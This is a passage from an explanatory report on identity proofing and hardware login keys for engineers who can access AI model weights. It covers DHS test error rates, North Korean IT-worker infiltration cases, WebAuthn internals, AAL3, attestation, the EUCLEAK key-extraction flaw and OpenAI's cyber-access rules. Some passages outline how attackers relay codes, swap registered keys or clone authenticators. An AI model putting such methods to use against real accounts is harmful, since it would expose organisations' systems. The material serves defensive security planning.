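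Seven of the nine systems kept wrongful rejections below 3 per cent on all three phones under office lighting when staff guided the volunteers. Four did so when volunteers followed on-screen instructions by themselves, and only one did in dim light. One system that rejected nobody under office lighting rejected 66 per cent of volunteers who used an iPhone in dim light. A statistical model fitted to all the results predicts that a 1.4 per cent error rate in the office would rise to 2.8 per cent with automatic capture and 5.4 per cent in dim light.

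Errors also accumulate from one check to the next. Suppose that a developer combined Microblink's document check, Identy's liveness detection, and a face comparison product from Shufti, which reported wrongly rejecting fewer than 0.68 per cent of genuine matches. If the errors were independent, the share of genuine applicants who pass all three would be about

0.9685 × 0.94 × 0.9932 ≈ 0.90.

DHS examined more than 3,000 combinations of systems in its first round of tests, and Vemury said that only 5 per cent of them passed at least 90 per cent of legitimate users. At a 90 per cent pass rate, one in ten legitimate users would fail, even though the developer had bought some of the best products in the tests.

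This accumulation of errors only slightly hinders an impostor with a good forgery. He has the same small risk as everyone else of failing the face and liveness checks, but his main obstacle is still the document scanner.

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) tested whole products rather than separate parts, and counted an error whenever a system rejected a person who presented their own document. One product had an error rate of 10.5 per cent, plus or minus 4.5 points, according to a summary by Digital Government Hub, an online resource on public services. The study classed this product as equitable because its errors did not differ significantly between demographic groups. Another product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. A developer that used such a product would send Black engineers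 through an exceptions process more often than their colleagues, which is unfair to them and weakens security if that process is easier to deceive.

### What a rejection means

Because impostors are rare, most of the people a proofing system rejects are honest. Suppose that 10,000 people apply, 10 of them impostors, and that the whole process passes 5 per cent of impostors and 98 per cent of genuine applicants. It would then reject about 200 genuine applicants and 9 or 10 impostors. The assumed pass rate for impostors is within the range of DHS's document results, and the rate for genuine applicants is higher than the software achieved in most of the tests.

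| | Impostors | Genuine applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 10 | 9,990 |
| Pass | 0.5 | 9,790.2 |
| Fail | 9.5 | 199.8 |

On average, the process accepts 0.5 impostors and rejects about 209 people, of whom about 200 are genuine applicants. An issuer that treats every failure as attempted fraud would therefore be wrong about 95 per cent of the time (199.8 ÷ 209.3). Biometric Update reports that DHS's tests led to a similar warning against assuming that rejected applicants are fraudulent.

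A developer controlling access to weights has far fewer applicants, and an adversary may be trying to get in, so impostors could make up a larger share. If one of 200 applicants were an impostor, the same rates would lead to about five people being rejected, four of them honest. With so few rejections, security staff can look into each one.

The issuer also has to decide how often a rejected applicant may try again. A second try helps honest people a great deal. If a genuine applicant fails 2 per cent of the time and her attempts are independent, she fails twice only 0.04 per cent of the time, so the number of wrongly rejected people in the example falls from about 200 to 4. But it also nearly doubles an impostor's chance of passing, from 5 per cent to 9.75 per cent. With *k* independent tries, his chance is

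1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is about 14 per cent for three tries and 51 per cent for 14. If all ten impostors could try 14 times, about five of them would get credentials. Two or three tries seems a reasonable limit, since almost all of the benefit to honest applicants comes from the second one.

Real attempts are not fully independent. An engineer who fails in a dim room will probably fail again if she retries there with the same phone, so retries help her less than calculated. An impostor who reuses a poor forgery may also fail every time, but one who learns from each rejection could do better than calculated.

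A limit on attempts is useful only if the issuer can recognise a returning applicant. Counting attempts per name is not enough, because an impostor can return under another stolen name. The issuer could compare each new face with those of people it has rejected, but it would have to keep biometric data on many people who have done nothing wrong and have no account. The issuer also can't count an impostor's attempts at other companies.

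### North Korean workers in remote jobs

The North Korean government has placed IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, mainly to earn money. The published cases show how a patient, state-backed group goes about getting employee accounts. They do not measure how well NIST's proofing levels work, because most of them involve ordinary hiring checks rather than proofing to one of those levels.

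In July 2024, the American security training company KnowBe4 reported that an impostor had applied for a software engineering job on its internal AI team. According to *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024), he passed four video interviews, a background check and a reference check. The background check came back clean because he was using the valid identity of a real American. The photograph on his application was a stock picture that he or his associates had altered with AI.

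The interviewers confirmed that the man on the screen matched the photograph, but he had supplied both the face and the photograph, so the match showed only that they were consistent with each other. Comparing his face with the portrait on a passport chip or in a motor vehicle department's files would have tested his claimed identity against an image he did not control. Video calls are weak evidence in any case. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) reports that many of these candidates use AI tools to change their voices or appearance during calls.

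KnowBe4 sent the new employee a laptop, which began loading malware as soon as he received it. Security software raised alerts at 9:55 p.m. on 15 July. When staff contacted him, he claimed to be fixing a problem with his router, then said he could not take a call and stopped responding. The company isolated the laptop about 25 minutes after the first alerts. It says it lost no data, partly because new employees start in a restricted area without access to production systems.

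The malware exposed him after the identity checks had failed to. A worker who just did the job might have stayed much longer, and Sjouwerman notes that workers in these schemes usually do the work they are paid for. He later acknowledged that the background check seemed inadequate, since the names on the records were inconsistent, and that the company may not have vetted the references properly.

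In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges over a much larger operation. According to the indictment, the defendants used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024. Helpers in the United States set up companies with websites to make the workers look legitimate. They also received the employers' laptops at their homes and attached equipment that let the workers operate them from abroad. One American had agreed to plead guilty, but the rest of the account is alleged.

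A second indictment from the same announcement describes a group that used false identity documents combining stolen and invented details. A blockchain company in Atlanta hired one member in about December 2020, and a Serbian company hired another in May 2021. The Serbian company later hired a third member on the second one's recommendation. The first two gained access to their employers' virtual currency and together stole about $915,000 in early 2022. By then, the man at the Atlanta company had worked there for more than a year, long enough to earn trust and access that a new recruit would not get.

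In other cases the real owner of the identity took part. According to the Justice Department, three Americans pleaded guilty in November 2025 to lending their identities to workers they knew were outside the country. They hosted the employers' laptops and helped the workers pass vetting. Two of them, including one on active duty in the US Army at the time, took drug tests for the workers. The guilty pleas make these facts firmer evidence than the June indictments.

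These cases cannot show what share of impostors succeed, because prosecutors count only the companies that hired the workers. But they show that the calculation about retries applies across an industry. A developer that allows two attempts may face a group that has already practised on a hundred other employers.

The victim most similar to an AI developer is a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, someone abroad used a company laptop to access its files and stole data that included technical information under US export controls. The June announcement does not mention model weights. The same method could give an outsider an employee account at an AI developer, especially if the company hires remotely and posts equipment to whatever address a new employee gives.

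### People who tell the truth about who they are

Proofing cannot detect candidate placement, in which an adversary prepares someone to apply under her real name. She would pass even if every error rate in the DHS tests were zero.

RAND listed an attack only if it had evidence of real use, testimony from several experts that such use had occurred, or agreement among most of the experts who commented that the attack was emerging and likely. Two of its 32 interviewees specialized in insider threats. One of its examples, Kim Philby's career in British intelligence, shows that states have been willing to spend years on this method, though it does not indicate how many have tried it on AI developers.

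The North Korean workers are a different problem. Almost all of them depended on a false name, so better proofing could have stopped many of them. If proofing makes forged and borrowed identities harder to use, an adversary may turn to candidate placement, which is slower and requires a willing person with the right skills. Proofing therefore makes infiltration harder even where it cannot detect the agent. Detecting the agent depends on vetting and on what the developer lets one employee do alone.

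### Whether proofing in person solves the problem

Issuers could respond to the poor results of remote systems by proofing everyone at an office, as IAL3 requires. This helps most against false faces, because the issuer controls the camera and an agent in the room is much more likely than software to notice a mask.

In-person proofing also helps against forged documents, because the agent can handle the card and the issuer can use better equipment than a phone camera, though a well-made forgery may still get through. The DHS tests covered remote products and include no error rate for a trained agent at a desk, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. If the applicant has a passport with a chip, most of the benefit comes from checking the digital signature, which the issuer can also do remotely if the applicant's phone can read the chip.

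When an impostor uses someone else's documents, the result depends on whether the owner is helping him. An impostor with a stolen passport has to sit in front of an agent and risk arrest, which would deter many of those now working from abroad, though someone who closely resembles the owner may take that risk. An owner who has lent his identity can come to the office himself. The Americans who took drug tests for North Korean workers could have passed IAL3 in their own names, with real documents and their own fingerprints, and then handed the job to someone else.

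In that case the proofing would have been accurate, and the failure would have changed from a borrowed identity to the fourth kind, a truthful applicant working for an adversary. The developer's best chance of catching the switch is to have the candidate's interviewers meet the person who comes to enrol, but this works only if the stand-in did not also attend the interviews.

On-site proofing does nothing to detect a spy who, like Philby, uses a real identity. It does give the developer the spy's name, confirmed face and fingerprints, which may discourage someone who would have to keep living in the same country after a theft. It is less likely to discourage someone whose government has promised to get them out.

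## What a hardware authenticator proves

Suppose the engineer has passed in-person proofing and the issuer has registered a security key to her account. When she logs in a month later, the server receives a short signed message, and nobody checks her face or passport again. What the login proves about her depends on the contents of that message.

Most security keys follow FIDO2, a set of specifications from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), usually shortened to WebAuthn, is the part that covers websites and browsers. It is a general standard for logging in to web services and was not written for model weights. People often call the login key it creates a *passkey*.

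### Registering a key

WebAuthn uses pairs of mathematically related keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can check them but cannot make them. A service stores only public keys, so a thief who steals its database cannot use it to log in.

Registration has five steps.

1. The server sends the browser a random number called a *challenge*, along with its own domain name and an identifier for the engineer's account.
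2. The browser confirms that the page may use that domain name and passes the request to the security key.
3. The engineer touches the security key and, if the server requires it, enters a PIN or presents a fingerprint.
4. The security key generates a new key pair for this account on this site. It returns the public key and an ID for the pair, and never reveals the private key.
5. The server checks the reply and saves the public key and the ID in her account.

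Because the device makes a different key pair for every site, two services cannot compare public keys to find users they share. W3C also forbids services to put an email address or username in the account identifier, and recommends 64 random bytes instead. The server sends the user's name separately, and the security key may store it as a label but cannot check it. The link between name and key therefore depends on who was holding the device at step 3, which the issuer's procedure for registering keys determines.

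### Logging in

A login uses the same private key to sign a new challenge.

1. The server generates a fresh challenge of at least 16 random bytes.
2. The browser writes a short text record called *clientDataJSON*. It contains the type of operation, the challenge, and the *origin*, which is the web address of the page that made the request.
3. The browser runs this record through SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a 32-byte *hash*. A change to the record would produce a different hash. The browser sends the hash and the site's domain name to the security key.
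4. The security key looks for a private key that it created for that domain, then waits for a touch and, if required, a PIN or fingerprint.
5. It assembles a second record, *authenticatorData*. In an ordinary login this is 37 bytes long: a 32-byte hash of the site's domain name, one byte of yes-or-no flags and a four-byte counter.
6. It signs the two parts together, where ‖ means joining them end to end:

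   signature = Sign(private key, authenticatorData ‖ SHA-256(clientDataJSON))

7. The server looks up the public key in the engineer's account, computes the hash of clientDataJSON for itself, and checks the signature and each field.

The signature covers 69 bytes. An attacker who records a signature cannot reuse it, because the next login will have a different challenge and the hash will not match.

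Four of the flags matter here. The *user presence* flag means that someone interacted with the authenticator, normally by touching it. The *user verification* flag means that the authenticator accepted a PIN or a biometric. The *backup eligible* flag shows whether the private key may be copied to other devices, which the authenticator fixes permanently when it creates the key. The *backup state* flag shows whether the key is currently backed up. The server must reject a reply that marks a key as backed up but not eligible for backup.

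The counter helps the server detect cloned keys. Suppose the server's last recorded value is 41 and an attacker has cloned the engineer's key. He logs in with the clone, which sends 42, and the server records it. When the engineer next logs in, her key also sends 42. Since this is not higher than the recorded value, the server can flag a possible clone.

W3C describes such a mismatch as a signal rather than proof of cloning, since a faulty device or replies that arrive out of order can also cause it. The mismatch does not show which device is the clone, and some authenticators have no counter and always send zero. For someone guarding weights, the bigger problem is that the warning in the example comes after the attacker has logged in, and one session may be enough to steal the weights.

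### One login, field by field

Suppose the engineer logs in at login.example.com, and the service registered her key under the domain example.com. The table shows what the server can conclude from each signed field if her authenticator is genuine and nobody has extracted its private key.

| Signed field | Value in this login | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the site's domain | SHA-256 of "example.com" | The authenticator used a key that it had created for this site | Whether the page or the laptop was free of malicious code |
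| User presence flag | Yes | Someone interacted with the authenticator | Who it was, and whether they understood what they were approving |
| User verification flag | Yes | The authenticator accepted a PIN or biometric | Whose PIN or finger it was |
| Backup eligible flag | No | The authenticator created the key to stay on one device | Whether a flaw in the hardware lets someone extract it |
| Backup state flag | No | No backup exists, which the previous flag already implies | Nothing further |
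| Counter | 42, after 41 | The server has not seen a clone get ahead of this device | Whether someone has a clone and has not used it yet |
| Type of operation | Login | The signature was not made for a registration | What she will do once logged in |
| Challenge | The server's latest random number | Someone used the private key after the server sent the challenge | Who operates the session afterwards |
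| Origin | https://login.example.com | The browser reported this address for the page | Whether the browser was honest |

The first six rows come from the authenticator and the last three from the browser, which affects how far the server can trust them. The security key signs the browser's hash without examining the record it was computed from, and many keys have no screen to show the engineer what she is approving. If malware controls her laptop, it can request a login to the real site, wait for her to touch the key, and obtain a valid signature.

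The assumption that the private key cannot be extracted is just as important. Someone who extracts it can write authenticatorData with both user flags set to "yes" and sign it. The server would then receive evidence of a touch and a PIN entry that never happened.

### Why a look-alike site gets nothing usable

An attacker might set up a copy of the login page at login-example.com and persuade the engineer to visit it. If she used a password and a six-digit code from her phone, she could type both into his page, and he could enter them on the real site before the code expired.

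To log in to example.com as a user who has a security key, a phisher first requests a genuine challenge from the site and forwards it to her browser. He then has to name a domain. If he names example.com, the browser refuses because his page does not belong to that domain. If he names his own, her security key has no private key for it and cannot sign the challenge. He could trick her into registering a new key on his site, but the real server would not recognise it.

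The server's checks are a second barrier. If a faulty authenticator did sign for the wrong site, the domain hash or the origin would be wrong, and the server would reject the reply. The engineer never has to notice the odd address. NIST's authentication guidelines (Temoshok et al., SP 800-63B-4) define *phishing resistance* as a protocol's ability to keep secrets and usable replies from an impostor site without relying on the user's vigilance. They exclude every method in which the user types in a code, since an impostor can relay the code.

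A key registered under example.com also works for pages on its subdomains, so an attacker who takes over a neglected page at forum.example.com can request signatures from the key. The server can reject those signatures by accepting only the exact origin of its login page. A developer can also register keys under a narrower domain name used only for the systems that hold weights. Neither measure helps if malicious code runs on the login page itself. W3C warns that code running within a credential's scope can invalidate all of WebAuthn's security guarantees.

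WebAuthn also relies on the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. If an attacker obtained a false certificate for example.com and could redirect the engineer's traffic, her browser would treat his server as the real one. Temoshok and colleagues therefore rank WebAuthn's method, which they call *verifier name binding*, below *channel binding*, in which the signature also covers an identifier for the encrypted connection. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the engineer and another to the real server, so a signature made for the first is invalid on the second. Few criminals can obtain a false certificate, but the difference matters to a developer that expects attacks by states.

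This case for security keys rests on the design of the protocol. It can't be used to predict how many accounts a company will lose, because that also depends on which other login methods the company accepts. If the engineer can click "I don't have my key" and log in with a password and a texted code, the attacker's page only has to show her the same option. Accounts without keys are also easier targets, and W3C notes that a carelessly designed login page can reveal which accounts lack them. An account is only as resistant to phishing as the weakest login method it accepts, so a developer should remove the alternatives to keys for anyone who can access weights.

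### The signature does not name a person

A valid signature shows that a registered private key signed this server's challenge. If the user verification flag is set, it also shows that someone entered the right PIN or presented an accepted biometric on the device. The 69 signed bytes don't include the engineer's name. The server looks up the name in the identity record for the account linked to the key. That name is correct only if the person using the authenticator is its registered holder.

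W3C cautions in the WebAuthn standard that user verification does not give the service "a concrete identification of the user". Two verified logins with the same key indicate that the same user performed both, but the standard treats everyone who shares an authenticator as one user. Two colleagues who share a key and know its PIN therefore count as one user, as do two people who have enrolled fingerprints on the same device.

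Part of the reason is privacy. Under WebAuthn, the authenticator compares biometrics itself and sends the server only a yes or a no, so an attacker who breaks into the server finds no fingerprints to steal. This also means the server cannot compare the finger on the device with the one the issuer recorded during proofing. An engineer proofed at IAL3 has a fingerprint on file, and her security key may read fingerprints too, but nothing in WebAuthn checks that both belong to the same person.

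The NIST standard has the same limit. Temoshok and colleagues write that its authentication levels are meant to protect against credential theft, not against a holder who deliberately shares her credentials. They add that, in most cases, very few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing. A developer that requires the standard's strongest login therefore makes it hard for a thief to impersonate the engineer, but does little to stop her from giving a friend her key and PIN.

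Servers can also fail to get the evidence that WebAuthn offers. User verification defaults to "preferred", under which the server accepts a login even if the flag is not set. If the server requires no other factor, anyone who finds the engineer's key could log in with a touch. To prevent this, the developer has to set user verification to "required" and have its server check the flag at every login.

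If the engineer registered her key without a PIN, the first later login where the flag indicates a PIN does not count as a second factor, because whoever has the key may have just set the PIN. W3C recommends that the server ask for an additional factor of equivalent strength before relying on the flag.

### Four kinds of credential

A developer can choose among several kinds of credential that rely on a private key. They differ mainly in where the key can be moved.

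A *device-bound passkey* stays in one piece of hardware, such as a separate security key or a protected chip inside a laptop or phone. If the engineer loses the device, she loses the passkey, so W3C recommends registering more than one authenticator to each account.

A *synced passkey* can be copied between devices through a cloud account, such as the one that backs up a phone. It resists phishing just as well, because the browser and the server make the same checks. But an attacker who takes over the cloud account or abuses its recovery process may be able to load the passkey onto his own phone. Some services also let people share synced passkeys, and Temoshok and colleagues note that some providers encourage this as a safer alternative to sharing passwords.

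That makes sense for a family's streaming account, but using a synced passkey for access to weights would make the developer's security depend on how a consumer cloud company handles people who say they have lost their phone. An employer can reduce the risk by managing its staff's devices and cloud accounts, and NIST requires US federal agencies to do so if they use synced passkeys for their own systems. Refusing synced passkeys is simpler, and a server can do this at registration, before any copy exists, by checking the backup eligible flag.

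*PIV cards* are the smart cards that US federal employees and contractors use. Each card holds a private key and a certificate, which is a statement signed by the issuing authority that links the key to the cardholder. Other organisations can check this link more easily than an entry in one server's database. The certificate identifies the cardholder, but anyone who has the card and its PIN can use it. PIV cards resist phishing through channel binding, which protects them better than passkeys against an attacker with a false website certificate.

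Engineers often reach servers through SSH, a protocol for typing commands on a remote machine, rather than through a browser. An ordinary SSH private key is a file on a laptop, which malware can copy. With a *hardware-backed SSH key*, making a signature requires a security key or smart card, so copying the file is not enough. The signature covers an identifier for the connection, so a false server cannot relay it to the real one. However, SSH lacks the browser's check on domain names, so on a first connection the engineer may have to decide for herself whether she has reached the right machine. If she is wrong, the false server can read whatever she types.

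| | Can the private key leave the hardware? | Protection against relaying | Eligible for AAL3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device-bound passkey | Not by design | Domain name | Yes, if the device meets the other requirements |
| Synced passkey | Yes, through a cloud account | Domain name | No |
| PIV card | Not by design | Encrypted connection | Yes, if the card meets the other requirements |
| Hardware-backed SSH key | Not by design | SSH connection | Probably, if the device is validated and the login also requires a PIN or other second factor |

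A developer that requires passkeys on its website but accepts ordinary SSH key files on its servers leaves attackers an easier way in, because someone who copies a key file does not need the engineer's passkey.

### Authentication assurance level 3

NIST grades logins on a scale of three *authentication assurance levels* (AALs), separate from the identity assurance levels for proofing. AAL1 can be satisfied with a password alone. AAL2 requires two factors, such as a password and a device, and the service must offer a phishing-resistant option. Temoshok and colleagues set these main requirements for AAL3:

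- The user proves control of a cryptographic authenticator and supplies a second factor, which can be a PIN, a password or a biometric.
- The private key is *non-exportable*. The authenticator generates, stores and uses it in protected hardware that other software cannot read.
- The login resists phishing, through either name binding or channel binding, and an attacker cannot replay an old login.
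- The user responds explicitly to every login request, for example by pressing a button, so that malware on the laptop cannot use the authenticator silently.
- A laboratory has validated the authenticator's cryptography under FIPS 140, a US government standard, at its lowest level or above.
- The user logs in again, with both factors, at least every 12 hours. The standard also recommends ending a session after 15 minutes without activity.

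A security chip inside a laptop can qualify for AAL3, but a thief who takes the laptop then has the authenticator as well. A separate key reduces this risk only if the engineer doesn't leave it plugged into the laptop.

The standard requires a PIN of at least four characters and recommends six. The PIN can be this short because the authenticator must lock after at most ten wrong guesses in a row. If the engineer chose her PIN at random, a thief would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it if it had four digits and a 1 in 100,000 chance if it had six. People tend to choose memorable numbers, so a thief's real chances are higher, and the standard recommends blocking common choices such as 123456. The limit on guesses doesn't stop someone who watched her type the PIN or whom she told.

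AAL3 describes the strength of a login, not how thoroughly anyone has verified the account owner's identity. An account's identifier may be a pseudonym, so the account can meet AAL3 even if nobody has proofed its owner. A developer that wants both a strong login and a verified identity has to require both, for instance AAL3 and IAL3.

AAL3 looks like a sensible minimum for access to weights, because AAL2 permits synced passkeys and typed codes, and an ordinary security key can meet most of AAL3's requirements. The 12-hour session limit seems long for someone with permission to copy weights, since an intruder who captures a session in the morning could keep using it until the evening.

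### What key attestation adds

Everything so far assumes that a real security key is replying. WebAuthn also allows authenticators made entirely of software, and a program could set the user verification flag on every login without asking for a PIN. The server needs a way to tell a hardware key from a software authenticator.

*Key attestation* is a manufacturer-signed statement about the device that holds a private key. The manufacturer installs an attestation key in each device at the factory. During registration, the device uses this key to sign the engineer's new public key and a 128-bit number that identifies the make and model. The server checks the signature against a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer. The FIDO Alliance runs a directory of such certificates that also describes each model's security features.

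A server that checks attestation can require particular authenticator models. Without the check, the model number is unverified. A device with no attestation key can sign the statement with the new private key instead. W3C calls this *self attestation*, and it provides no evidence of who made the device.

Attestation usually identifies the model of a security key, not the individual device. Even if the developer accepts only one model, an attacker can buy the same one. Malicious code on the registration page could then replace the engineer's public key with one from the attacker's key, and the attestation would be genuine. The attacker would have to keep intercepting her logins to avoid discovery, because her own key would fail if a login reached the real server.

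A further option, *enterprise attestation*, can include a serial number that is unique to the device and survives a factory reset. An employer can use it to confirm that the key being registered is the one it bought for the engineer. This makes enterprise attestation more useful than ordinary attestation to a developer guarding weights, though it still doesn't show who is holding the device.

The serial number is also the clearest example of how attestation can reduce privacy. If every device had its own attestation certificate, services could compare certificates and track one person across websites. Standard WebAuthn therefore bars the serial number outside enterprise use, and manufacturers often give a whole batch of devices the same attestation key. However, an attacker who extracted that key from one device could make fake devices that appear to come from the same batch, and services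 might have to stop trusting new registrations from any device in that batch.

The loss of privacy is small for staff with access to weights, because their employer already knows who they are and issued the device. It is larger for members of the public who use a model through an interface and may want to keep that account separate from the rest of their lives. Temoshok and colleagues make a similar distinction, recommending attestation for the government's own staff and contractors but advising against turning away members of the public who cannot provide it, because many would then use a login that is easier to phish.

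### EUCLEAK and the limits of hardware

Private keys that a manufacturer designed to be non-exportable can sometimes be extracted. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security laboratory NinjaLab found a way to extract them from security chips made by the German company Infineon, and named the attack EUCLEAK. With an extracted key, an attacker could build a working clone of someone's authenticator.

According to NinjaLab, the attacker needs physical access to the device, expensive equipment, custom software and technical skill. Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware* adds that the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the targeted account.

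The best-known affected products are Yubico security keys. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), lists YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than 5.7.0 and YubiHSM 2 devices, which protect keys on servers, with firmware older than 2.4.0. Biometric Update also names Yubico's Security Key and YubiKey Bio series. Other products that use the same Infineon software may be vulnerable. The chips are also common in electronic passports, but NinjaLab had not checked whether the attack works on those.

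Roche began reporting the flaw in April 2024, and Infineon confirmed on 26 July that it had a tested patch, according to SC Media. Kondziela (2025) confirms in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable. Owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so a developer with older keys has to replace them. Attestation can help identify these keys, because a manufacturer may include the firmware version in the certificate.

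NinjaLab advises that using an affected key is still safer than using none, since these devices are mainly meant to stop phishing. This is good advice for nearly everyone, but a developer guarding model weights is in a different position because the cost of the equipment would not deter the state-backed groups that RAND's upper security levels are meant to stop. Their main difficulty would be taking an engineer's key and returning it before she noticed.

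SC Media reports that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years. Other chips may have similar unpublished flaws, so a developer should treat copying a hardware key as very difficult but not impossible.

An attacker might also tamper with a security key during manufacture or delivery. RAND's 2024 report lists security keys among the equipment vulnerable to this kind of supply-chain attack. Attestation is a weak defence because an altered device may still hold a genuine attestation key. A developer can make it harder to target a particular engineer by buying security keys in bulk through ordinary channels and assigning them at random, though this does not help if the attacker has altered the whole batch.

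## How authenticators are issued, replaced and revoked

Binding registers an authenticator to a person's account, and is meant to ensure that the key belongs to the person who passed the identity check. If it belongs to someone else, a sound check and a key that nobody can copy are of little use. Temoshok and colleagues require the issuer to list every authenticator bound to each account, with the date and time of each binding, and recommend recording the network address or device that the request came from. An attacker who can add his own key to an engineer's list can log in as her without stealing her key or breaking its cryptography.

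### Binding in one session or two

Proofing and binding are easiest to connect when they happen in one visit. The agent compares the engineer's face with her licence, then watches her plug a new security key into the issuer's computer, choose a PIN and register the key, so nobody has a chance to take her place between the two steps.

The main remaining risk is that malicious code on the registration page replaces the user's public key with an attacker's. When someone registers an authenticator from a second device, Temoshok and colleagues recommend that the person then log in with it to confirm that the binding worked. Doing this on a different computer would also reveal a swapped key, unless the attacker controls that computer too.

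Suppose the issuer proofs an applicant on Monday but has no hardware keys in stock until Thursday. On Thursday, it has to establish that the person at the desk is the same applicant. Checking the person's licence again would provide only weak evidence, since an impostor could bring a forgery. The issuer should compare the person with the photograph or fingerprints it took on Monday.

An engineer may also add keys months later, without meeting anyone. She logs in with an authenticator she already has and registers the new one. If *A* is the highest authentication level her account can currently reach and *N* is the highest level at which she will use the new key, the standard requires her to log in at level

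min(*A*, *N*).

Under this rule, if a user's account has only AAL2 logins, such as a password with a typed code, adding a first AAL3 hardware key requires only an AAL2 login. A phisher who relays the password and code could add his own hardware key and log in at AAL3 from then on. A developer can prevent this by registering the first hardware key in an attended session and requiring that key to add any other authenticator.

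When the new authenticator is built into another device, such as a phone, the engineer transfers a *binding code* between that device and a computer where she is already logged in. The code works once and expires within ten minutes, and the issuer must not email it. An attacker can still phone her, pretend to be from the IT department and ask her to read out the code. The issuer must therefore notify her of every new authenticator through a separate channel and tell her how to cancel one she did not add.

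### The US federal smart card

The PIV card is a useful model because one standard covers its whole lifecycle. Biometric Update's *NIST updates federal PIV standards to better align with FIPS 201* reports that roughly five million cards have been issued. The cards give access to buildings and computer systems in general, and the standard was not written for AI model weights.

NIST's *FIPS PUB 201-3* sets two objectives that matter especially for binding. The person who receives the card must be the same person who appeared for proofing and whose fingerprints the government checked. The process must also prevent a single corrupt official from issuing a card under a false identity or to someone not entitled to one.

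1. An official with the authority to do so requests a card for her.
2. She appears in person with two original identity documents, and trained staff examine them.
3. Staff take a full set of fingerprints for the background investigation. They also take two fingerprints and a facial image for the card.
4. If enrolment takes several visits, software compares her each time with biometrics from an earlier visit, and the two must match.
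5. The officials responsible for vetting decide whether she is eligible.
6. At hand-over, the issuer compares her with the biometric records on the card or in her file, and releases the card if they match.

If the match at hand-over fails, the recipient must produce two identity documents, and an operator compares the recipient's face with the photograph printed on the card. That photograph comes from enrolment, so an impostor would need to look like the enrolled person as well as carry good forged documents.

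To limit corruption, the agency must divide the work so that nobody can issue a card without another authorised person's cooperation. An AI developer could do the same by having a manager request the key, one member of the security staff verify the engineer's identity, and another hand over the key.

NIST also recommends logging who did what, when and where, including the name and role of whoever took the biometrics. The general proofing standard does not require this.

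A developer should not copy every part of the federal process. The federal process requires one strong and one fair identity document but does not require staff to check the details with the issuers. NIST accepts this because it treats the federal background investigation that every cardholder undergoes as a compensating control. Few private employers can order an equivalent investigation, so a developer should still check identity details against outside records. Agencies may also issue a card once the investigation has begun and an FBI criminal history check has raised no problem, which seems too early for someone who will be able to copy weights.

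Each card is valid for at most six years. At renewal, the issuer does not have to repeat identity proofing if the employee matches the biometrics it still has on file. It can use the same biometric records for up to 12 years. The new card receives new login certificates, and the issuer revokes the old card and destroys it if possible.

An agency may issue a card under an approved pseudonym to protect an employee from harm or harassment. A developer worried about attackers identifying its staff could do the same for people with access to weights, provided it keeps a protected record of the person behind each pseudonym.

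### Handing over, posting or buying a key

| Route | What connects the key to the proofed person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over in person | A biometric match at the desk | Corrupt or careless staff |
| Posted to a remote worker | Control of the address, plus whatever check precedes registration | Someone else may receive the parcel |
| Bought and registered by the user | The login or session in which she registers it | The issuer does not know which key should be hers |

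Delivering a security key to the right address shows only that someone there could receive it. The Americans who helped North Korean workers received employers' laptops at their own homes, and could have received security keys the same way. Even if the employee is honest, a housemate or thief could take the parcel.

A developer can reduce the damage by posting keys before registering them to any account, since an unregistered key gives no access. When the parcel arrives, an agent could call the engineer on video, compare her face with her enrolment record and watch her touch the key as the server receives its registration. Enterprise attestation could confirm that the key's serial number matches that of the key the developer posted. This is still weaker than meeting in person, because the engineer controls the camera and someone else could operate the real key off screen.

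NIST has stricter rules for federal employees who live far from an issuing office. They can collect their cards at a supervised station, much like the kiosks that the general standard allows for IAL3. Local staff guard the blank cards, and an employee whose biometrics do not match must collect the card in person at the issuer's facility. A developer could instead pay for the small group with access to weights to travel to an office.

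If people buy their own keys, the issuer doesn't have to ship them, so an attacker can't intercept a company parcel. Temoshok and colleagues recommend accepting users' own authenticators where practical so that people don't have to carry many of them. The issuer must still establish that each device is suitable, and for some high-security uses it may want key attestation. But if an attacker takes over an engineer's session and registers a key of the same model, the issuer has no purchase record or serial number to distinguish it from the engineer's own key.

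### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme combines identity checks with keys that users supply themselves. It lets approved security researchers and organisations use models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. Members use these models through OpenAI's services and do not receive the weights.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. OpenAI accepts individual applications only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red, for advanced security testing, is available to approved organisations and, as an exception, to a few individuals.

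In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced an optional setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or security keys. From 1 June, individual members who used the most capable and permissive models had to turn the setting on, but they could still use passkeys stored in software.

OpenAI next required hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* and *Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) by Yubico, which sells hardware security keys, both give 1 September as the starting date. OpenAI later gave existing individual members until 1 October.

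OpenAI's requirements for security keys became stricter. An earlier version of its help page specified a "FIDO-compliant physical security key". The newer version requires that the exact model have current FIDO2 certification, that its private keys be non-exportable, and that it provide attestation during registration. It also excludes two TrustKey models without giving a reason.

Still, the page requires members to have two secure sign-in methods, and only one has to be a qualifying hardware key. The other can be a passkey that meets the general account rules. If a member normally signs in with a synced passkey, an attacker who takes over her cloud account may not need the hardware key. A developer protecting weights should require the hardware key at every login.

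Individuals also have to prove who they are. Biometric Update reports that the identity verification company Persona runs this process, which includes a government ID check. OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device.

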